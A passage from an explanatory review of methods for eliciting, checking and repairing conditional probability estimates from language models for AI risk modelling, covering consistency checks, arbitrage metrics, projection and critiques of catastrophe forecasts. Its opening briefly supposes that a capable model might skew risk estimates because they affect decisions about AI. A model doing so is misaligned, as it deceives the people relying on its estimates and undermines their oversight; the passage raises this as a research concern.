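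Some participants doubted that simulated experts had been shown to be valid, but there was strong interest in finding out whether they are, because few human experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Selby and others in which language models gave informative starting probabilities for statistical models, but favored well-documented settings and were inconsistent with each other. They also raise the problem of circularity, since the systems estimating the risk are the same kind as those being assessed. A capable model might recognize that its answers will affect a decision about AI and skew them accordingly, and a Bayesian network would combine the skewed answers in the same way as any others.

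The report's most important near-term priority is to set up institutions and rules that let people keep developing, validating and reviewing risk models. It also recommends building several models with different structures and comparing them. If their estimates of the expected damage differ but all show one defense helping more than another, that ranking may be usable even though the damage estimates are not. The report does not settle how to combine models with conflicting results, or what standard of validation would be enough for disasters that have not happened.

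## The view that stated conditionals should be tested and repaired before use

Holders of the third view prefer to find the contradictions that a Bayesian network avoids by using one answer for each entry in its tables. They ask a language model logically related questions in separate conversations, measure how much the answers conflict, and adjust them until they are consistent before calculating a risk. The main attraction is speed. An analyst can find out in minutes whether the model's estimate for theft and attack together matches the product of its estimates for theft and for attack given theft, but can't yet check a forecast about a billion-dollar attack.

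### Checks that involve conditional probabilities

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out ten checks, each with a logical relation between some questions and a rule that the answers must obey. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and two wordings of one question must get the same answer. Three of the ten involve conditional probabilities:

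- The product rule for two events: P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B).
- The product rule for three events: P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B) = P(A and B and C).
- Expected evidence: P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)(1 − P(B)).

In the running example, where every probability is conditional on the release, the two-event rule compares 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 with the model's direct estimate of the probability of both theft and attack. The three-event rule compares the path probability, 0.0015, with the direct estimate for theft, attack and huge damage together. The expected evidence rule is the law of total probability with two cases. Unlike the product rules, it includes futures off the path, so it can test a direct estimate of P(H|D).

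All three checks need some probabilities that are not conditional on the other events. Another check, which is not among the ten, needs only conditionals:

P(A|B) × P(B|C) × P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) × P(A|C).

For any three events with nonzero probabilities, P(A|B) × P(B|C) × P(C|A) must equal P(B|A) × P(C|B) × P(A|C). If we write each conditional as a ratio, such as P(A and B)/P(B), both sides have the same three overlaps on top and P(A) × P(B) × P(C) underneath. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for each conditional on the left and 0.6 for each on the right. The products are 0.125 and 0.216, so the answers contradict each other, though any two of them could both be true. P(A|B) = 0.5 and P(B|A) = 0.6 mean that A is less likely than B. By the same reasoning, B is less likely than C, and C is less likely than A, which is impossible.

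A set of conditionals can pass this check and still be incoherent. Suppose P(A|B), P(B|A), P(A|C) and P(C|A) are all 0.9, while P(B|C) and P(C|B) are both 0.1. The product around the cycle is 0.081 in each direction, so the set passes. But because each pair of conditionals is equal, the three events must be equally probable. If 90% of A-cases are B and 90% are C, at least 80% are both, so P(B|C) must be at least 0.8. Linear programming would detect this inconsistency.

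### The arbitrage metric

Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. If a bookmaker's prices never moved, the trader could repeat the same bets forever and make unlimited profit from even the smallest contradiction. They therefore imagine an automated market maker that changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. A trade on a conditional question produces no gain or loss if the condition fails.

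The trader looks for the new prices with the highest guaranteed profit. That profit is the arbitrage metric, and the new prices are a coherent replacement for the old ones. Suppose a model gives P(A) = 0.5, P(B|A) = 0.4 and P(A and B) = 0.3, although the first two imply 0.2. The best new prices are about 0.529, 0.466 and 0.247, and the trader makes the same amount whatever happens:

| What happens | P(A), 0.5 to 0.529 | P(B given A), 0.4 to 0.466 | P(A and B), 0.3 to 0.247 | Total |
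|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.0566 | +0.1529 | −0.1960 | +0.0135 |
| A without B | +0.0566 | −0.1166 | +0.0735 | +0.0135 |
| No A | −0.0600 | 0 | +0.0735 | +0.0135 |

For the product rule, Paleka and colleagues derive a guaranteed profit of −2 ln(√(xy) + √((1 − x)(1 − y))), where x is the joint probability implied by the links and y is the model's stated joint probability. With x = 0.2 and y = 0.3, the profit is 0.0135. The repaired joint probability is halfway between x and y in log-odds.

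A set of answers fails a check if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly what a trader could make from a model that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The example above therefore fails. The metric is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. If a model gives 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its negation, the sum is also off by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057.

Even so, the threshold is lenient for rare events. In the Dutch book example, the links implied 0.03 for theft and attack, and the direct answer was 0.05. The profit is only 0.0026, so these answers pass, as would any direct answer from 0.0055 to 0.073. But 0.03 and 0.05 are on opposite sides of the example's 4% limit for release. An analyst who works with small probabilities needs a stricter threshold, preferably one based on how large a contradiction must be to change the decision.

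### Why the checks allow for noise

A test with no tolerance for contradictions would reject almost every forecaster. A model may give a candidate a 48% chance of winning in one run and 50% in the next, and Paleka and colleagues don't consider that a reason to discard the model. Their other measure, the frequentist metric, compares a contradiction with the noise expected from a good forecaster. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports the share of simulations in which an event happens. Its estimate of a probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n.

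Let a, b and c be the stated values of P(A), P(B|A) and P(A and B). A small error in a changes the product ab by b times as much, and a small error in b changes it by a times as much. If the errors are independent, the variance of ab − c is about

[b²a(1 − a) + a²b(1 − b) + c(1 − c)]/n.

The metric is the absolute value of ab − c divided by the square root of the expression in square brackets, after adding 0.001 to that expression to avoid division by zero. A check fails if the metric is above 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations, a 99% confidence level, for a forecaster with 400 simulations. The answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give a metric of 0.1/0.558, or about 0.18, so they fail here too.

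The figure of 400 was chosen to make the two metrics agree on simple cases, and was not derived from the noise of a real model. The expected-evidence metric is again lenient about rare harms. If the model in the running example gives 0.02 for P(H|D) when its other answers imply 0.00247, the metric is about 0.12, so an eightfold contradiction passes the test.

Random variation explains little of the incoherence in at least one model. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, for probabilities about the next day's stock returns. Across five passes through the questions, 95% of the answers did not change, so averaging the five reduced the incoherence only modestly. A tolerance set to allow for random variation will also let through contradictions that the model would repeat every time.

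### The checks on models from 2024

Paleka and colleagues ran their checks on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. They used 1,000 of the generated questions to compare consistency with accuracy. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and the answers were known by September 2024.

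GPT-4o combined these questions into logically related sets. A language model scored candidate pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check to avoid pointless combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A language model also rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation. Each forecaster then answered every question separately, usually for 5,000 sets in total. The researchers tested some models twice, with and without an instruction to reason before answering.

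The forecasters that violated the two-event product rule least also tended to have the lowest Brier scores. With the arbitrage metric, the correlation between violations and Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For the three-event rule, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.75. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, predicted forecasting accuracy less well. Their correlations with Brier score were 0.55 and 0.38.

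The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations, from ten checks, two metrics and two sets of questions, each based on only a few forecasters. The expected-evidence check did much worse, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11 on the arbitrage metric. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. The product rule did well on both sets, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for later models. They add that it arises partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

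Failures were common even in o1-mini, which they regarded as one of the best reasoning models of its time. The table shows how often it failed by the arbitrage metric:

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule, two events | 41% | 66% |
| Product rule, three events | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |

An analyst should read the paraphrase row before concluding that a model misunderstands conditional probability. If o1-mini often gave clearly different answers to two wordings of the same question, the wording may also have caused some of its other failures.

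### Does coherence indicate accuracy?

The closest later study supports the link between coherence and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. For each combination, they asked 14 questions about which range the next day's return would fall in. They then computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar of total bets. This equals the smallest amount x for which the answers can be made coherent by changing each one by at most x. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. The gap of 0.0334 allows a guaranteed profit of about $0.011 per dollar bet. Raising the first two answers and lowering the third by about 0.011 each closes the gap.

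The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91. However, incoherence varied by a factor of about 100 between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would improve their accuracy scores. The questions covered single events and combinations of events, so the study is not a replication for conditional probabilities.

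Training a model to forecast can also improve its coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did on Paleka and colleagues' checks before and after such training. Violations of the rule that limits the probability of two events together fell by 75%, and violations of the rule that an event can't be more probable than its consequences fell by 67%, but consistency on negation got worse. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracts coherent probabilities from a model's internal representations by imposing the rules of probability on them. The extracted values are better for models whose stated answers are more coherent.

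Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster is useless despite being perfectly coherent on any set of questions.

Incoherence proves that at least some of a forecaster's estimates are wrong. Suppose a forecaster always gives 0.6 to one of two opposite outcomes and 0.5 to the other. The true frequencies add up to 1, so at least one estimate must be off by 0.05 or more. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) derives bounds on calibration error from incoherence. Such bounds can show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but low incoherence doesn't show that it is well calibrated.

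Incoherence also doesn't show which number is wrong. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) describes a forecaster whose current estimate differs from the average of the estimates it expects to give after new evidence. If the difference is D, a bettor who trades at both sets of prices can be guaranteed to lose up to D/(1 + D) of their initial wealth. With a direct estimate of 0.04 and an average of 0.1, that is 5.7%. According to the paper, this result concerns internal consistency, and neither prediction is necessarily inaccurate.

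The correlations between consistency and accuracy across models are useful for choosing among 15 models, but an analyst with one model and a dozen estimates needs to know which estimates to trust. That requires evidence that, within one model, the answers that clash most are also the least accurate. The correlations could also disappear if developers started training models to pass the checks, a danger Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

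Related questions can reveal weaknesses that repetition misses, at least for facts. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Across several models, answers held up better if the model was also right about neighbouring facts. For Qwen2.5, one form of misleading pressure lowered accuracy by 16.0 points in the third of answers with the best results on neighbouring facts and by 25.7 points in the third with the worst. This supports testing an estimate with related questions, though the study didn't cover stated probabilities.

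The checks only work if the analyst asks the questions separately. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, incoherence almost disappeared. A model given every question together can make its numbers add up without having any more information about the stock. Some irrelevant notes, such as a user's remark that their gut feeling was around 70%, greatly increased incoherence. A model that passes the checks when asked one way may therefore fail them when asked another way.

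### Repair by projection

Once a set of estimates has failed, the simplest remedy is to replace it with the closest coherent set. Mathematicians call this a projection. The result depends on how one measures distance. For stated values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the arbitrage metric gives 0.53, 0.47 and 0.25, while minimizing the sum of the squared changes gives about 0.53, 0.44 and 0.23. Neither method uses information about which of the three answers was wrong.

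*Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies projection for a system whose workings are hidden and whose answers may not fit any joint distribution. For instance, the system might give an attack the same probability with and without a theft, but give a theft a higher probability with an attack than without one. In the paper's main theorem, each query is for the probability of one yes-or-no variable, given the values of all the others. Three variables allow 12 such queries, and ten allow 5,120.

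The method takes answers to a random sample of these questions and fits a joint distribution to them, with one parameter for each variable and one for each pair of variables. The same pair parameter determines both the probability of theft given attack and the probability of attack given theft, so the two can't contradict each other. Misfit is the average relative entropy between the original answers and those the fitted distribution would give.

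Some misfit remains even with unlimited queries, because the original answers contradict each other and a distribution built from pairs can't represent every three-way relationship. The theorem gives the extra misfit from seeing only a sample. With d variables, B queries and a limit R on the overall size of the parameters, it is, up to constant factors, the smaller of R√(d/B) and d²/B. No method can do better in the worst case. Four times as many queries would cut the extra misfit to between a half and a quarter of its size.

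This guarantee is of little use for a short chain of risks. It requires the number of queries, B, to be at least a constant times d³, where d is the number of variables, but no more than the cube root of the number of possible questions. If the constant were 1 (the theorem doesn't specify it), meeting both conditions would take at least 45 variables and about 91,000 queries. For three events, an analyst can ask all 12 questions. The guarantee also covers only closeness to the best coherent version of the answers, which can be far from the truth.

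Wu and colleagues tested a related method on TabPFN-v2, which is not a language model but a model that predicts entries in data tables. For each row, they kept the model's direct probabilities for two variables and searched for a joint distribution that fitted its conditional probabilities. On a dataset about cars, the average misfit was 0.504 when the two variables were assumed to be independent and 0.040 with the fitted distribution. Some reduction was expected, because independence was among the distributions the method searched.

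Fitting conditionals in only one direction gave a more useful result. In mushroom data, fitting the probability of class given cap colour also improved the fit in the other direction, but fitting the probability of colour given class made the other direction worse than assuming independence. In bank marketing data, fitting one direction had no clear effect on the other, and fitting the reverse again made the other direction worse. An analyst who repairs estimates of theft given attack therefore can't assume that the repair has improved attack given theft, which is the link the chain uses. Wu and colleagues don't claim that any of this improves predictive accuracy.

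### Why some coherent set is always more accurate

There is a mathematical argument that repair should help. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. Joel Predd and colleagues extended this in 2009 to a wide class of accuracy scores. In 2010 the philosophers Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew argued for coherence by appealing to accuracy rather than bets.

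For two opposite outcomes with estimated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Switching to this pair lowers the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if the first outcome happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the second does. Both reductions equal the sum of the squared changes, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives the general version. If the true probabilities are coherent, moving the estimates to the nearest coherent point, called their projection, lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. The proof relies on the angle at the projection, between the lines to the original estimates and to the true probabilities, being at least 90 degrees.

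That proof requires the average of any two coherent sets to be coherent too, which can fail when a list mixes conditional and unconditional probabilities. For P(A), P(B|A) and P(A and B), both 0.2, 0.8, 0.16 and 0.8, 0.2, 0.16 are coherent. Their average is 0.5, 0.5, 0.16, which is not, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. De Finetti's solution resembles the void bet. A conditional estimate gets a score only if its condition comes true. With this rule, the earlier example again has a coherent rival with a lower total squared error in every case:

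| What happens | Stated: 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | Coherent: 0.525, 0.46, 0.2415 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.100 | 1.093 |
| A without B | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| No A | 0.340 | 0.334 |

The theorem guarantees that such a set exists, but an analyst may choose a different one. The arbitrage repair of 0.529, 0.466 and 0.247 scores better than the stated values in every case under the logarithmic score, but its squared error is slightly higher if A doesn't happen (0.341 against 0.340). The guaranteed improvement is also tiny when the contradiction is small, even if the estimates are badly wrong.

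Projecting estimates onto the nearest coherent set can reduce their total error while making the estimate an analyst needs less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second can't be more likely than the first, and the closest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, projection improves both estimates. If they are 40% and 30%, the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025, as the theorem requires, but the first estimate goes from exactly right to five percentage points too high.

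The argument also depends on the questions being logically related in the way the analyst thinks. If the model interprets one of them differently, as most of the simulated experts did with the ransom question, its answers may already be coherent, in which case the repair will introduce an error. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to check the relations between their questions. They then reviewed 50 approved sets of each of three types by hand and found no mistakes, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6% for each type.

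### Repairs tested against outcomes

The 2024 study included a repair system, ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, it generates related questions, asks the underlying model all of them, calculates the best coherent prices, and returns the new price for the original question. The system's answers are still not fully coherent, because each question gets its own set of related questions. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the system answers about 0.55 to the first and 0.65 to the second. Applying the system repeatedly to its own answers can close the gap, but with all ten checks, each question takes 49 calls to a language model, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini.

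Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only three checks, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The table gives results on the news questions after four rounds of repair, with lower values better throughout:

| Check used for repair | Violation of that check | Violation of the two-event product rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.062 to 0.131 | 0.185 to 0.201 |
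| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.062 to 0.071 | 0.185 to 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.062 to 0.040 | 0.185 to 0.173 |

Each repair worked on the check it targeted, but repairing negation doubled the violation of the product rule and made the forecasts less accurate. An invented example shows how a negation repair can break the product rule. Suppose a model gives P(A) = 0.6, P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(A and B) = 0.3, which satisfy the rule, but also gives 0.5 to "not both A and B". The repair raises P(A and B) to about 0.40 and leaves P(A) and P(B|A) unchanged if they agree with their own negations. The product of P(A) and P(B|A) is then still 0.3, which no longer matches P(A and B).

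Repairing estimates with the expected-evidence check improved both their consistency with the product rule and their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they saw no reliable improvement in accuracy or on checks they hadn't used for the repair. The gain could also come mostly from asking more questions and combining the answers, and little from making the answers coherent. The researchers suggest comparing the system with a model that reasons through the related questions before answering.

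Yuan and colleagues make a similar comparison with a newer model, using forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Claude Opus 4.7 generates related questions for each one, and GPT-5.1 answers each separately and gives its reasons. A smaller model, which they trained for this task, then reads all the answers and reasons together and revises the estimates. Its training rewards accuracy on past questions, coherence, and staying close to the original estimates.

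| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Revision using the forecaster's reasons | −9.3% |
| Average of ten answers to the same question | −6.6% |
| Plain projection | −2.8% |
| Same revision without the reasons | −2.7% |
| Untrained language model asked to reconcile the answers | +4.0% |

Plain projection removed every contradiction the study measured, but improved accuracy less than asking the same question ten times. The untrained model also produced perfectly coherent answers, but they were less accurate than the originals. The trained reviser left some contradictions and had the best Brier score. Most of its advantage came from the reasons, since without them it did no better than plain projection. This supports treating a contradiction as a prompt to examine why the answers differ. If one answer assumes that thieves would sell the weights and another that they would use them,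 the analyst can decide which assumption fits the scenario, whereas projection only finds the nearest coherent numbers.

The method of Yuan and colleagues handles opposite outcomes, complete lists of alternatives, and events that imply one another, but not conditional probabilities. ArbitrageForecaster never used the product rule for repair. So none of these experiments tested whether repairing conditional probabilities such as P(M|D,T) to satisfy the product rule makes them more accurate, although a risk calculation depends on them.

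## The view that such estimates cannot support an inference

Sceptics think that checking and repairing a set of estimates achieves little if nothing supports the estimates. Some argue that nobody has the evidence to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, and others argue that a single probability hides how little its author knows. Both arguments apply to human experts as much as to AI systems. A further argument, which applies only to AI systems, is that a language model may have no degree of belief for its number to express.

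### Missing evidence

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on forecasts of human extinction from AI. A forecaster could try to persuade a doubter by pointing to similar past events, a tested theory, or a record of good forecasts, and they find all three lacking. They reissued the essay in October 2026, adding that newer estimates were no more rigorous.

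Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

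A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed events. Scientists have never directly observed a very large asteroid impact, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology will progress and how governments will respond.

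That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, at least 100 times what the lowest quarter of the forecasters gave. Few participants changed their minds. The participants' written reasons contained little quantitative modelling, especially of how likely a bad outcome would be *given* powerful AI, which is the sort of conditional estimate required for a chain of risks.

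Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of past forecasts is almost no help in judging who is skilled at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that it gives 1% to any event less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F has the better logarithmic score (which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened). With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

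Those figures are so high partly because F and G forecast different events, and luck in which events happen affects their scores much more than the difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. About 1,000 of those would be for events with a true probability below 1%. F's forecasts imply that about five of these 1,000 events will happen, and G's imply ten.

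Unlike a person, a language model could make 100,000 forecasts about events that happened after its training data ended, so this part of the argument is weaker for AI systems than for people. However, the record would cover only that model, and developers replace their models within months. The events would also have to resemble the one in question, which raises the reference class problem again.

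An explicit risk model doesn't solve the problem either, because the model may be wrong, and an analyst can't use it to calculate the probability that it is. Suppose the analyst calculates a risk of 0.0015 from the model, guesses that there is a 5% chance the model is badly wrong, and guesses that the risk is 0.1 in that case. The total is 0.95 × 0.0015 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0064, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the guesses.

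These objections apply less strongly to estimates of damage above $1 billion than to estimates of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor describe uniqueness as a matter of degree. They favor quantified forecasting in general, including forecasts of AI milestones such as economic effects, and think that even extinction forecasts may help companies with their private decisions. Some links in a risk chain have plenty of data. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them and reason through their causes step by step. Data on the success rates of hacking agents likewise allowed Lorenz and Fritz to check their simulated panels. There is far less data on thefts of advanced models' weights. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its links, so even if the link from theft to attack is tested,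 the result still depends on an untested estimate of theft.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay replies that the risk could also be high, so the policies should do good in that case too. The reader also asks how they can claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if the risk is so hard to estimate. I think the reader is right. A government that rejects every estimate still has to choose a policy, and it can't compare policies without some view of how likely their outcomes are.

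### Whether a model has degrees of belief

When a person gives a 30% chance of rain, we usually take the number to express how strongly they believe it will rain. Philosophers call this strength a credence. If a language model has no credences, it's unclear why its numbers should follow the rules of probability.

*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break a rule that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such rule applies to it. The paper classes models trained only to predict text as arational, even if they represent the world internally. A belief is defective if it is false, but a text predictor's internal state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. The text these models learn to predict is full of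 contradictions, so a good predictor might give more than 50% to both a claim and its negation.

Further training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states can acquire truth as a goal, and Hofweber and colleagues think they may then count as beliefs. The accuracy argument for coherence applies to such a model as it does to a person. They acknowledge the possible objection that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

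But this defence of coherence doesn't fully apply to the numbers in a risk chain. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim by the ratio of word probabilities described earlier, but they count all answers that assent or dissent instead of only "True" and "False". They set aside beliefs about probabilities, and a model that answers "0.3" is making a claim about a probability. They also hold that Bayesian rules for updating don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as a model's evidence.

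Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject calculating a model's credence by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.35, "no" 0.15 and "probably" 0.4. The formula gives 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 and ignores the likeliest answer, even though "probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the confidence the word conveys. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number has a different weakness, because the model may give another number when asked again. They conclude that models may plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the methods of measuring them are doubtful. Early measurements did little to remove the doubt, since Freedman and Toni (2025), in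 *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that the models of the time lacked coherent credences.

Other philosophers treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) rejects several arguments that they cannot have beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that an internal representation should count as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model. Coherence alone is not enough, because many internal structures could be roughly coherent.

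The most direct test so far is *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, in which Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments. They prompted the models in 16 ways for each case, sometimes asking for a probability and sometimes for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the remaining answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. With the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even for an area or a type of prompt that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their method. Weaker models were much less predictable.

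If having a belief just means behaving predictably as if one had it, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs. It doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate, and the cases didn't include rare disasters. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons. An analyst who asks for three links in three separate conversations may therefore be multiplying estimates based on different assumptions about the thief.

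*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. A belief is fully stable if its probability stays above a threshold when the model supposes any other statement it doesn't reject, and the measure records how far a belief falls short of this. The standard makes sense for settled facts, but a risk estimate should change when an analyst adds a relevant condition.

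A simpler answer to the whole argument is that a number can be useful without being a belief. A barometer has no beliefs about the weather, but people can compare its readings with the weather that follows. Keeling and Street make a similar point about engineers who want only calibrated estimates, to whom it doesn't matter whether credences lie behind them. The demand for coherence then applies to whoever uses the numbers. A company that works with both 0.03 and 0.05 for the same event may make inconsistent decisions whether or not the model believes anything. But people trust barometers because of their record, and for rare harms there is hardly any record.

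### What a single number hides

Lohn illustrates hidden ignorance with a six-sided die that has three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, we might say 1/3, the share among the sides we can see. But depending on the other three sides, the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, and someone told only "1/3" would not know that. The roll itself is random, but this range comes from ignorance, and we could eliminate it by looking at the other sides.

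As one remedy, Wilson and colleagues recommend interval probabilities, which are ranges, and suggest comparing them with familiar events. An assessor who says "between 25% and 50%" thinks the event is at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as one head in one flip. Wilson and colleagues also want each estimate to come with a description of the knowledge behind it and a rating of that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak.

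With the ranges used earlier for theft (0.05 to 0.2) and for an attack given theft (0.1 to 0.5), the probability of theft followed by an attack is between 0.005 and 0.1. The point estimates in the running example, 0.1 and 0.3, give 0.03, or 3%, which is below the 4% limit in the earlier example of a company's release rule. A manager who sees only the 0.03 would approve the release, but the range extends above the limit, so the estimates don't settle whether the release meets it.

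The manager still has to decide, and whether the interval is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose theft and attack together would cost the company $500 million, and a safeguard would prevent them. The expected loss without it is between $2.5 million and $50 million. A $1 million safeguard is worth buying across the whole interval, so buying it is the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A $10 million safeguard is worth buying only if the probability is above 0.02, so either choice implies a judgment about whether it is, even if nobody writes a number down.

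Averaging over the uncertainty would produce a single figure again. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on AI forecasting, warns that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose each of two links is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, independently of the other. The mean of their product is about 0.0014, but the median is 0.0001, and four-fifths of the mean comes from the one case in nine where both links are 0.1. The mean is a bad guide to the typical case, but it is still the right figure for a decision about expected losses, because most of the expected loss comes from that one case.

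Lohn would also ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is, with whatever remains out of a total of 1 counted as ignorance. On Lohn's formula, the probability is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the combined strength of the evidence for and against. A policymaker would want to know how much ignorance lies behind an estimate, because 0.25 could come from an expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or from one with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and almost total ignorance.

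Combining such answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each leaves the remaining 85% or 80% unassigned because they don't know what will happen, their combined evidence for a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. If each instead assigns the remainder to there being no catastrophe, the combined figure is about 0.04 under one common rule and 0.03 under another. Lohn accepts that the rules can give strange results, and that experts are still trying to "quantify the unknowable".

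A language model's interval may also understate its uncertainty, as the simulated experts' overly narrow ranges did. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, ranges contained the true value at most 80% of the time. Even at that rate, if misses were independent, both ranges in a two-link chain would contain their true values only 64% of the time.

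## Do models state conditional probabilities coherently?

Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, whether or not those numbers express beliefs. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (January 2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events and of combinations of those events. The answers broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's answers do, though larger models deviated less.

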